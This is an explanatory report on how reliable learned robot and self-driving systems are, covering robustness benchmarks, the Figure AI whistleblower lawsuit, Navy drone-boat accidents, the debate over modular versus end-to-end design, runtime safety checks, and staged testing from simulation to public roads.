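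### What newer models have improved

Robot models have become more robust since 2025, but unevenly. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested the model ABot-M0 on 10,030 task variants from LIBERO-Plus. The model's success rate was 80.0 percent, down from 96.8 percent on the standard tasks. Changes in lighting or background hardly affected it, but its success rate was only 66 percent when the camera was moved and 61 percent with a new starting pose.

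The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded 96 percent of the time when its starting pose changed, but only 61 percent when the camera moved and 58 percent when the layout changed. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that performed just as well when researchers reworded its instructions, but whose success rate fell to 9.8 percent when the camera moved. Six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) averaged 58 percent success with a changed camera.

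Engineers can't assume that every model has the same weak points. *Leap-VLA* did worst under extreme lighting and on unfamiliar table textures, the kinds of change that ABot-M0 handled best. General-purpose language models, which researchers have also begun using to control robots, have different weak points again. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) found that moving the camera lowered the model Sol's score the least, by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

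Ordinary wear can have similar effects. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tested nine recent models on the same tasks while changing only the robot's hardware and set-up, for example by shifting a camera mount or wearing down the gripper pads. Their average success rate fell from 93 percent to 77 percent at the middle level of severity and 51 percent at the highest. Training on altered images did not help with faults that left the images unchanged.

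The standard score is also a poor guide to which model will cope best with disturbances. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), one model scored 95 percent on the standard tasks and another scored 94 percent. With disturbances such as blocked views and delayed movements, the first scored 50 percent and the second 58.

### Tests on real robots

Most of these experiments used simulators, which make it easy to change one condition exactly. Fewer controlled tests have used real robots, but they found similar problems. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) had an arm place headphones on a stand, with the camera in a position not used in training. A policy trained with several camera positions succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts, and a new training method raised this to 14. With a laptop lid, which is larger and easier to handle, the new method succeeded all 30 times.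 *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) found that two real-robot policies got much worse under most visual changes, although one still completed a short task every time when its camera images arrived late.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven robot policies at seven universities. Evaluators chose their own scenes and tasks, then ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which. The project made 612 such comparisons and ran 4,284 individual trials. Its rankings matched the policies' overall performance better than rankings from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. But because each evaluator could change everything at once, the results can't isolate the effect of a single condition.

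Simulation can still be useful for comparing policies. *RoboLab* (2026) ranked four policies in a simulator and got the same order as RoboArena. The chance of two random rankings of four policies matching is 1 in 24, though four is a small sample. In the same simulator, the policies were very sensitive to a displaced wrist camera, so a wrist camera, which protected models in LIBERO-Plus, can also become a weakness if somebody knocks it.

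In the largest real-world test, Nguyen and colleagues made 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites in September and October 2026, using five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose AI models. All eight struggled to complete tasks reliably. In a separate part of the study, they trained the robot models on demonstrations of particular tasks. The models' rankings then differed greatly between types of robot, with an agreement score of 0.24, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no agreement.

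On a walking humanoid, no model completed any of the five tasks, and average progress ranged from 13 to 23 percent. The models weren't good enough at the tasks. Distribution shift is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had recorded the demonstrations on the same robot in the same place. An engineer can plan around a robot that always fails more easily than around one that succeeds 97 percent of the time until its camera moves.

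### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes much of the complaint. Gruendel alleges that Figure had no formal safety procedures or incident reporting when he arrived, and that its leaders disliked written product requirements. He says that in impact tests in July 2025, the Figure 02 robot produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot punched a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator, narrowly missing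 an employee. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) adds an allegation that a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head.

Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and calls his allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". It gave the same answer in a statement that Landes published in *The Steel-Door Warning* in April 2026.

Gruendel had direct access to the robots and the test data, but he has a financial interest in the case. Even if everything he alleges is true, much of it has little to do with learning. The impact tests measured how hard the robot could hit, which depends on its motors and any limits that engineers set. A missing emergency stop or incident log is a management failure.

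The punch is the allegation most relevant to unpredictable learning. Figure's robots run on a learned system called Helix, and according to Gizmodo the complaint mentions Gruendel's concern about the unpredictability of the AI. But the passage about the refrigerator says only that the robot "malfunctioned". The cause could have been a bad output from the network, a faulty joint sensor or an error in the ordinary control software.

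The trial may not settle the question either. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's analysis, explains that the claims concern retaliation and wrongful dismissal. Under one of the California laws involved, a court presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, though the employer can rebut that presumption. A court could therefore rule for Gruendel without deciding why the robot hit the refrigerator.

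### The US Navy's drone boats

The drone-boat accidents happened during military trials. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an autonomous boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the previous month. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, another drone boat hit the stalled boat from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes video of the collision, in which the second boat approaches at high speed while the first drifts.

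Weeks earlier, in a separate test, a support boat was towing an autonomous vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and the two boat makers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. Two other sources said the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris says it stands behind its product.

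The collision looks like a perception failure, because the second boat drove straight into a stalled one, but it may have detected the stalled boat and failed to receive or carry out a command to stop. The towing accident looks more like a communication fault, since a boat under tow has little reason to accelerate, whatever its cameras detect. Reuters does not identify a learned component as the cause of either accident, and the anonymous source's account points mainly to faults in how the systems and people worked together.

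### How far the comparison with cars holds

Almost all the evidence that robots share the weaknesses of learned driving systems comes from experiments. Robot developers have borrowed a precaution from the car industry. Before a new policy joins RoboArena, a trained evaluator runs it in a few scenes and stands ready to intervene, a role Atreya and colleagues compare to a test driver's.

Robots have far less experience in ordinary use than driverless cars. The investor-research firm Sacra reports that Figure 02 spent about 1,250 hours loading parts at a BMW factory over 11 months. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is 10 million hours, or 8,000 times Figure 02's total at BMW. A fault that occurs on average once in 10,000 hours would have had a 12 percent chance of appearing at BMW. Sacra also reports that Figure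 sends new capabilities to its robots every week. If the BMW robots received every update, each version ran there for an average of about 26 hours.

Outsiders also learn less about failures in robots and drones than about failures in cars, which have crash reports and recall filings. The refrigerator incident became public through a lawsuit, and the drone-boat collision through videos that Reuters obtained. Neither event injured anyone, so even a rule requiring companies to report every injury would not have covered either.

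Lower speeds make many robot mistakes less dangerous. During a one-second error, an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels less than a fiftieth as far as a car at 50 km/h. Fast drones don't have this advantage, and neither does a humanoid that can swing its arm as hard as Gruendel alleges. Stopping can also be dangerous. The boat that stalled off California was drifting when the other boat hit it.

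## Is one large network harder to predict than a system built of parts?

Many failures remain unexplained because people outside the company can't tell which part of the software went wrong. The way a company divides its software partly determines how easily its own engineers can find the fault. Some companies build the software from separate modules, others train a single end-to-end network, and several now use a few large trained models that also produce results people can read. Each company's commercial plans depend on its choice being right.

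### Tracing a wrong turn

Suppose a driverless taxi makes a right turn into a street that a road crew has closed with a sign and a row of cones. It hits nothing, and an engineer has the recording.

If the taxi runs on separate modules joined by hand-written interfaces, the engineer can read what each module passed to the next. Suppose the perception module's list of objects includes all six cones, with their positions and sizes. The engineer then finds a rule in the planner that treats cones as a barrier only if they are less than 2 metres apart, but the crew had left gaps of 2.5 metres. The engineer changes the rule and replays the recording, and the taxi drives straight on.

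If the cones are missing from the list, the engineer can trace the error only as far as perception. Perception is usually a trained network, so the engineer can't tell why it missed them. The interface can also lose information. If it has no field for the text of a temporary sign, the words "road closed" never reach the planner, even if the camera captured them clearly. Agarwal (2026), General Motors' director of onboard autonomy, writes in *Compound AI* that modular systems are easy to inspect and test but adapt poorly to new places and rare situations.

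Good test results for each module aren't enough to predict how the whole car will behave. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose tracking a component's failures separately for each kind of situation, because one overall failure rate can hide a weakness, such as poor detection in heavy rain. They tested the method only on single components and left combinations of components to future work. They also think a single statistical model of an entire driving system is usually infeasible.

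A pure end-to-end network outputs only steering and acceleration, so the engineer has no list of objects to read. The engineer can replay the recording and watch the taxi turn right again, but finding the cause takes experiments. For example, erasing the cones from the images might change nothing, while erasing a van that turned right just ahead might make the taxi go straight. That would suggest the network was following the van. A scene with 20 objects has 190 pairs to try erasing and about a million combinations of any size. Even a clear result doesn't give the engineer a rule to edit, so the usual remedy is to train the network further and then test what else has changed.

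Waymo uses a few large models that it trains together. They produce readable results, such as objects and a road layout, but they also pass each other embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that carry learned information in a form people can't read. The engineer first checks the road layout, and if it shows the street as open, the model misread the scene. If the layout shows the street as closed, the fault is probably in the part that generates the path, and the engineer can also investigate why the runtime check accepted that path. This locates the fault almost as well as separate modules would. But the path generator also receives the embeddings, so the layout could be correct while other information in the embeddings, such as the van's turn, determined the path.

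### What the companies argue

In an August 2026 post, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, explained why the company rejects both older designs. Waymo calls a system of many small specialised models "modular spaghetti" that becomes "unmaintainable at scale", and warns that pure end-to-end networks risk "black box failures". It uses a separate AI-based layer to check every proposed path at runtime, and calls this check "non-negotiable" for driverless service.

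Thirumalai said in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found they could not meet its safety requirements at its scale of operation. The interview gives no figures for those trials. Axios also pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with 15 years of testing and driving data, and are harder for newer rivals to meet.

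Tesla argues the opposite. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, agrees that modules are easier to debug but thinks they put a low limit on performance. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) gave the example of chickens waiting to cross a road and geese that were just sitting on it. Somebody would have to give a perception module a category for what a bird intends to do. In another example, a car briefly used an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, a trade-off that is hard to write as a rule. In an earlier post, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy wrote that in a single network "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". This means training can use an error in steering to correct every part of the network, including the part that processes the images.

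Elluswamy also argues that training one large model on all the rare cases together avoids a "whack-a-mole problem", in which fixing one behaviour breaks another. Former Tesla labellers described the same problem in a system that Tesla says is end-to-end. They told Reuters that each update made some behaviours worse.

Besides driving the car, Tesla's model outputs vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries and explanations in words, which Elluswamy says engineers can use to trace a wrong action. The earlier post, translated in Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), acknowledges that debugging an end-to-end system can be difficult but says the extra outputs keep this from being a major problem. How much they help depends on whether the driving relies on them. A network could correctly identify a closed street in one output and still turn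 into it. Elluswamy said the extra outputs help produce the right action, but gave no measurement of how often the car's actions are inconsistent with them.

Elluswamy advised the audience to buy a Tesla, and the company has a large stake in this argument. It has shipped its software to 1.3 million vehicles that drive by camera, without lidar, and would face a large bill if driverless operation turned out to need more sensors.

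Wayve, a London company that licenses its driving software to carmakers, says that hand-written safety logic fails in the cases that matter most. Shirouzu, reporting for Reuters in July 2026, quoted Wayve's vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, as saying that such logic "becomes brittle" in situations that are hard to foresee. A system that needs no local maps or local rules is also easier to sell to carmakers worldwide, and Wayve has raised $2.8 billion on that prospect. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called Wayve's system the "most advanced" but said it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". His comment carries some weight because Nissan has invested in Wayve and plans to sell a van that uses the system.

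Wayve doesn't rely on data alone either. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said that more data will not by itself remove hallucinations and that the architecture has to be safe by design. Shirouzu reports that Wayve's software produces a safety map of the surrounding traffic and identifies safe paths through it.

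Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance chips and software, argues for structure and redundancy. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, and its technology chief, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, doubt that more data and larger models can reach very low error rates in a reasonable time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, start from the usual finding that a network's loss falls as a small power of the amount of data and the size of the model:

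loss ∝ (data and model size)^−0.1

A company would need 10⁴⁰ times as much of both to cut the loss by a factor of 10⁴, from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶. The figure is so large partly because it assumes that the extra data looks like the old data. Tesla picks out unusual clips from its fleet, and Mobileye has built a tool to find and reproduce rare failures, so the estimate doesn't apply to either company.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also make a point that bears more directly on predictability. Suppose a network always fails to recognise a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road. This situation is so rare that the average time between failures looks excellent, yet the failure is repeatable. Training does little to correct it, and nobody may know about it until it kills someone.

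Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) recommends separate components for sensing, planning and acting, with fixed safety rules that the system doesn't have to learn. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* adds two sensing channels, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar, and each builds a complete model of the scene. The company sells these components, and it plans to start its own US robotaxi service in 2027 with about 100 vehicles, according to Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*.

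The designs have more in common than the companies' arguments would lead a reader to expect. Waymo trains its models from sensors to path, much as Tesla does. Tesla and Wayve both produce intermediate results that engineers can read, and Mobileye uses some end-to-end learning. Neither Tesla nor Wayve describes quite the pure network that Waymo and General Motors criticise. A more important difference may be whether something separate from the driving network can overrule it. Elluswamy described two onboard chips that run copies of Tesla's networks and cross-check each other. This cross-checking protects against a broken chip, but not against a mistake that both copies have learned.

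### How a runtime check works

A runtime check limits what a learned component can do without having to predict what it will propose. Suppose the driving network proposes to overtake a cyclist at 40 km/h. The check works out where the car would be over the next few seconds and compares that path with the surrounding objects and the traffic rules. It can calculate the room the car needs to stop from its speed v, its reaction time t and its braking rate a:

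stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second), with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the answer is about 16 metres. With some invented limits, the check might look like this:

| Limit | Proposed path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Room to stop before the next object ahead | Needs 16 m, has 30 m | Pass |
| At least 1.5 m from a cyclist | 1.1 m | Fail |
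| Speed limit of 50 km/h | 40 km/h | Pass |

The check rejects the path if it breaks any limit. The car then needs a fallback, such as a second path that stays behind the cyclist or a controlled stop. An engineer who knows the limits and the numbers can work out the check's result by hand, but can't do the same for the network's proposal. Waymo's check also enforces hard limits, but according to Waymo it uses reinforcement learning and techniques inspired by generative AI as well, so engineers have to test those parts as they would any other learned component.

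Mobileye described a more elaborate arrangement in 2024. A primary system proposes a path, and a guardian system checks whether it is safe. If the check fails, the car follows a path from a separate fallback system. Mobileye wanted something like a majority vote among three systems, but a vote works only for yes-or-no questions. When choosing a path, one system might steer left, another right and the third straight ahead, leaving no majority.

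If each of the three systems is wrong with probability ε, the car follows a bad path in three cases. The guardian may accept a bad path from the primary system, or it may reject that path and the fallback may also be bad. It may also reject a good path in favour of a bad one. Each case takes two errors, so if the errors are independent:

probability of a bad path = 3ε² − 2ε³

If three systems decide by majority vote, each with an error rate ε of one in a thousand, and they fail independently, their combined error is about 3ε², or 3 in a million. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz note in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* that the error falls to the order of ε² only under that condition. If dense fog, for example, makes all three fail together once in 10,000 decisions, the combined error is at least 100 in a million, over 30 times as high.

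### Where the check fails

A check can only compare a path with the world as the car perceives it. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the check treats the road as empty and the path passes. Waymo calls its checking layer independent, but it wrote in its earlier post that the objects and road layout produced by the driving model make the onboard validation possible, and that the model also generates signals for it. The check may also use other sources, which Waymo has not described. But where it relies on the driving model's perception, the same error can affect both the model and the check. General Motors' design has the same weakness, since Agarwal writes that its guardrails can use the perception outputs. Mobileye's separate sensing channels are meant to address this problem, but they require more hardware.

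A car can also stay within every limit and still be somewhere it should not be. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead that leaves the lanes clear. A car could drive past the fire while keeping its distance and obeying every traffic law, but a sensible driver would turn around. Waymo leaves this judgement to the slower model that interprets the whole scene. Likewise, the Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses in 2025 hit nobody, so a check on distances alone would not have stopped them. Engineers can add a rule for each such case once they know about it, but learning was supposed to replace these lists of exceptions.

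The fallback can cause harm too. Stopping is reasonable when a lane is blocked but dangerous on a railway crossing. A strict check will also reject some good paths, and a car that then brakes for no visible reason surprises the driver behind it.

### Warning of unfamiliar input

Engineers can check the input instead of the path, and try to detect when it differs too much from the training data for the network to be trusted. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, built such a detector for a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles following a human driver. A trained network reads the speed limit signs, and the detector measures how far the image's colours are from those of the training images, separately for red, green and blue. It then draws random samples of training images to estimate how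 often familiar input would be at least that far away. If that would happen less than 1 percent of the time for any colour, the vehicle stops trusting the sign reading and switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

The 1 percent threshold largely determines the false alarm rate. The detector would wrongly flag 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent, of familiar signs if the three colours varied independently, and 1 percent if they always varied together. The miss rate is much harder to work out in advance because it depends on what the unfamiliar sign looks like. A sign in strange orange light should be easy to catch, but a forged sign with one digit changed has nearly the same colours as a real one and would probably get through.

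Most alarms can be false even if the detector is good. Suppose a vehicle passes 10,000 signs, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90 of those. With a 3 percent false alarm rate, it also flags 297 of the 9,900 familiar signs. Only 90 of its 387 alarms, or 23 percent, are real. If the vehicle slows down for every alarm, its engineers will be tempted to raise the alarm threshold, which will make the detector miss more unfamiliar signs.

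These rates are calculated, and measured rates from cars in service are hard to find. Teslas have a related monitor, which is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see properly. NHTSA found that it had failed to warn drivers in ordinary glare and fog. Because the agency was looking at crashes, its cases show that the monitor missed some dangerous conditions but not what share it missed.

### Do explanations help people predict a car?

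Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional tested whether a readable layer inside a trained planner helps people understand what the car is doing. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) presented the first version of their system, CW-Net, in a preprint, and *Nature* published the study in September 2026. CW-Net sits in the middle of an existing planner and translates its internal numbers into concepts such as "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner must use those concepts to choose a path. The team trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled driving scenes, according to MIT's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

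The team first tried CW-Net in a real car with a safety operator at the wheel. In one of three cases on a closed course, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers took the cone away. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" when there was none. In another case, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, so the operator assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. CW-Net indicated that the planner was not. A rule-based backup had been stopping the car, and the operator became more careful around cyclists.

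In the cyclist case, the runtime check stopped the car every time, but this also hid the planner's fault from the person who was supposed to notice it. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) adds that the planner was an earlier experimental version with known gaps, so the case is not evidence about Motional's current cars.

A larger online experiment, with 120 people, then measured how strongly participants agreed with a wrong explanation of the car's behaviour. Average agreement was 3.37 among those who saw CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 among those who did not, a difference of 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ratings followed bell curves, then about 87 percent of the time a randomly chosen person who saw CW-Net's explanations would agree less with the wrong account than a randomly chosen person who did not.

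This effect is large, but it concerns only how well people reject a wrong explanation of what a car has just done, which is easier than predicting what it will do next. MIT reports that online studies based on real situations in Las Vegas significantly improved participants' ability to predict the car's behaviour, but gives no effect sizes. The test-track evidence about prediction comes from a few cases chosen because the car behaved oddly.

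The explanations can be wrong. In the preprint, the concepts had a precision of 23 percent, so the concepts CW-Net reported usually didn't match the labels. Rare concepts tend to have low precision, because even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare, but someone watching the display would still see many mistaken messages. A concept can also be present without affecting the decision. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) gives the example of a car that registers "passenger pickup" while doing something unrelated, and proposes a training method that measures how much each concept contributes to the action.

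Motional has an obvious interest in showing that its cars are understandable, and several of its employees, including its chief executive, co-wrote the study. The study is still unusual because it tested people's understanding of a real car's planner. None of the companies' arguments about architecture include such a test.

### Is any design more predictable?

No public evidence shows that one of these designs is more predictable than the others. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Shirouzu, "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other." Waymo has the longest driverless record, but it also uses lidar, detailed maps, a restricted domain and remote assistance, so its record doesn't show the effect of its software design alone. Tesla's supervised cars have drivers who correct the cars' mistakes.

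The case that readable outputs make faults easier to find afterwards is stronger. The cone and cyclist cases both support it, and Elluswamy concedes the point about modules. But being able to explain a fault afterwards doesn't mean an engineer could have predicted it. Readable outputs also don't seem to reduce driving performance much. Tomov reports a difference of less than 1 percent when the team benchmarked CW-Net against leading driving algorithms, and *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an interpretable end-to-end model that beat the leading systems in the CARLA driving simulator.

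Some of the uncertainty would remain under any design. Nolte and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty in proving a driving system safe, even a hand-written one, comes from the open world, where developers can't foresee every situation. With trained networks, they argue, engineers also can't be sure that the data covers enough situations, and they can't inspect the network's mechanism.

A direct comparison would be fairly simple to design. Engineers from each company would predict in writing what their own car would do in the same 100 unfamiliar scenes, and each car would then drive those scenes in simulation. The company whose engineers were right most often would have the most predictable system, at least for those scenes. None of the companies appears to have published such a test.

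## How is a driving system tested before it carries passengers?

Engineers can't reliably predict a trained network's driving by inspecting it, so they have to test it. They usually start where a mistake can't hurt anyone and work towards busy streets. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists three basic types of testing: simulation, closed courses and public roads. Companies divide these into a longer series of stages, some of which overlap.

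Suppose a robotaxi company retrains its planner so that its taxis merge earlier when a road crew has closed their lane. The company then has to decide whether the new release is fit to carry passengers.

### Listing conditions and hazards

Engineers first write down the operational design domain, such as city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day and night, but not in snow. They then list what could go wrong at a lane closure. The taxi might enter the closed lane, cut off a van while merging, or stop and block the only open lane. For each hazard, they vary the details. Five cone spacings, four kinds of light, three kinds of weather, six traffic patterns and five positions for the workers make 5 × 4 × 3 × 6 × 5 = 1,800 scenarios.

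Listing hazards requires few resources and can expose a missing requirement before anyone drives. Uber's engineers, for example, might have noticed that they had made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. But the list will omit any hazard the engineers didn't think of. Before moving on, they need at least one test for every hazard and a definition of what counts as passing, such as staying at least a metre from every worker.

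The international standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. ISO 26262, the older standard for car electronics, covers malfunctions such as a dead brake sensor. If the camera works perfectly but the network mistakes three cones for litter, the problem belongs to ISO 21448. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain that the standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For lane closures, the four groups might look like this:

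| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A neat row of cones in daylight | Cones in front of a low sun, which dazzles the camera |
| **Unknown** | A row of barrels that nobody tested but the taxi avoids | A rope between two parked trucks that nobody tested and the taxi drives into |

The standard calls for developers to reduce the risk in both hazardous groups. They can fix a known hazard by improving a sensor, adding a backup or restricting where the car drives. They have to discover an unknown hazard before they can fix it, and this is the main purpose of the later stages. Testing can never show that no unknown hazards are left.

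### Log replay and closed-loop simulation

In log replay, engineers run the new release on sensor data from past drives and compare its output with that of the old release. This is a good way to find abilities that retraining has damaged. For example, they can list every cone that the old release detected and the new one missed, and hold the new release back until they have explained each miss and fixed the serious ones.

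Replay is much worse at judging the new merge. Suppose the recorded car merged behind a van, but the new planner merges two seconds earlier, in front of it. The recorded van can't slow down, so it drives through the taxi, and the test records a collision that a real driver might have avoided. Replay can also make a merge look easier than it would be. If another driver slowed down to let the recorded car in, the same gap appears in the replay, even if that driver would not have slowed for the new planner's different approach.

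In closed-loop simulation, the other vehicles react to the taxi, and the sensor data changes as it moves. Engineers can run all 1,800 scenarios with several kinds of driver in the next lane and see small steering errors build up. They can also find differences that don't appear in recorded drives, as Holtz and colleagues did with their two planners.

Most practitioners surveyed in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) relied on closed-loop simulation before going onto the road, because physical tests are expensive and complicated. But in about half of the follow-up responses, practitioners said that simulators may fail to capture real conditions such as changing light and sensor noise. About 30 percent of participants complained of a lack of dynamic simulation.

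To leave this stage, the release should do at least as well as its predecessor in every important type of scenario, not just on average. The engineers also need reason to trust the simulator's results.

### Simulated worlds generated by a network

Engineers have traditionally built simulated streets from 3D models, as in a video game, or reconstructed them from recorded drives. A reconstruction looks realistic near the recorded route but breaks down further away, where the cameras recorded nothing. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) introduced a trained network that generates the scene instead. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned to generate interactive 3D environments from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

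A simulation can begin with a real recording. The driving software receives the latest sensor data and chooses an action, such as steering left around the cones. The world model generates what the sensors would record next, the driving software responds to that, and the cycle repeats. In outline:

next camera and lidar data ~ model(earlier data, car's action, scene layout, text instructions)

Engineers can use the last three inputs to control the simulation. They can send the car along a different route from the recorded one to find out whether it could have merged safely instead of waiting. They can redraw the road, change the traffic lights or move other road users. They can also type a request for fog, darkness or a new scene. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded there. Long scenes take more computing power and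 their quality is harder to keep stable, so Waymo made a more efficient version of the model for them.

For the lane-closure release, engineers could take one recorded closure and generate it again at dusk, in heavy rain, and with a cone lying on its side. They could also generate closures unlike any the fleet has recorded.

The world model's main appeal is that it can generate such unrecorded scenes, but they are also the hardest to check. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a tumbleweed the size of a car. If no Waymo car has scanned an elephant with lidar, engineers have no real measurement to compare with the generated one. The world model is also a learned component and can have its own gaps. If it makes wet cones brighter than they really are, the taxi may pass a simulated test that it would fail in real rain. Waymo's announcement shows many generated scenes but gives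 no figures for how closely they match real drives.

A developer can simulate a hazard without its car being able to handle it. In February 2026, two months before the incident that led to its flood recall, Waymo published simulated scenes that included a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. A cul-de-sac is quite different from a fast road, and the recall filing doesn't show which floods Waymo had tested.

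### Checking simulated results against real ones

A simulator can miss failures that happen in reality, which creates false confidence, or produce failures that don't, which raises false alarms. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that tried to measure or reduce the difference between simulation and reality.

To compare simulation with reality, researchers may give the same detector real and simulated pictures of a street and count what it finds in each. They may also stage a scenario on a track and repeat it in simulation, or check whether simulated traffic has the same range of speeds and gaps as real traffic. Of the 235 studies, 132 made a direct or matched comparison with reality, 65 compared statistical distributions, and 21 used human or qualitative judgement. Some used more than one method.

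About 94 percent of the studies reported some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61 reported more than one of the four main types of measure, which are sensor and perception data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. This matters because a simulator can be accurate in one respect and wrong in another. It might produce convincing pictures of a wet road but let the car brake as if the road were dry. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that even a study covering several measures doesn't establish which discrepancy changed a test's result.

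For this reason, the gap has no single size that engineers could subtract from a simulated score. A company has to measure it for its own car, its own simulator and the particular claim it wants to make. Suppose the engineers stage 100 lane closures on a track and run the same 100 in simulation:

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | 4 | 3 |
| **Passes in simulation** | 4 | 89 |

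The simulator finds only four of the eight real failures, even though its verdict is right 93 times out of 100. With so few failures, the true share that it catches could be anywhere from about 16 to 84 percent, at a 95 percent confidence level. To narrow that range, the engineers would have to produce many more real failures, which simulation was meant to help them avoid. Some simulators also give different results when engineers run the same test twice, so one run of each scenario isn't enough.

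### Closed courses

On a closed course, the company drives a real car past real cones, with dummies in place of workers. The test now includes real brakes, sensor noise and processing delays. If the software takes 0.2 seconds longon the car's computer than it did in the data centre, a taxi at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres further before it reacts. A closed course can reveal failures, such as Cruise's collision with a toddler-sized dummy, without hurting anyone.

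The drawback of this stage is that few tests can be run. A crew that can set up 20 closures a day would need 90 days for the full list of 1,800, so engineers tend to choose those where the simulated taxi only just passed. They also need a standard to compare the car against. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) used a model of an attentive human driver, which is a stricter standard than the average driver because the average driver is sometimes looking at a phone. The release moves to the next stage when the real car stays within its limits and its results agree well enough with the simulated ones.

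Engineers can also combine the two methods in mixed-reality testing, where a real car drives on a track while software inserts virtual obstacles into its sensor data. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared this with pure simulation, a physical vehicle in a simulated environment, and fully real tests. Mixed reality gave more realistic perception than the other two substitutes for real tests, without being less safe. The experiments used a small-scale vehicle indoors, though, so the results may not carry over to a full-sized taxi.

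### Public roads with a person at the wheel

On public roads, the test includes people who don't know they are part of it. Drivers may close the gap when the taxi signals, or a worker may wave it into a lane that cones have closed. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, a safety operator sat in the driver's seat for most of the 20 million miles Waymo had driven on public roads by 2020.

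When an operator takes over, engineers can't observe what the system would have done next. If she brakes as a taxi drifts towards traffic cones, for example, they don't learn whether it would have corrected itself. They can continue the scene in simulation from the moment she intervened, but how far they can trust the result depends on how accurate the simulator is.

Supervision also gets harder as the software improves. If a car needs an operator to intervene once every 10,000 miles and she covers 100 miles a shift, she will have to act in about one shift in 100 but must stay alert through all of them. The Uber operator in Tempe, who was looking at a phone, failed to do this. Companies can rotate operators, limit their hours and monitor their attention, all of which costs money.

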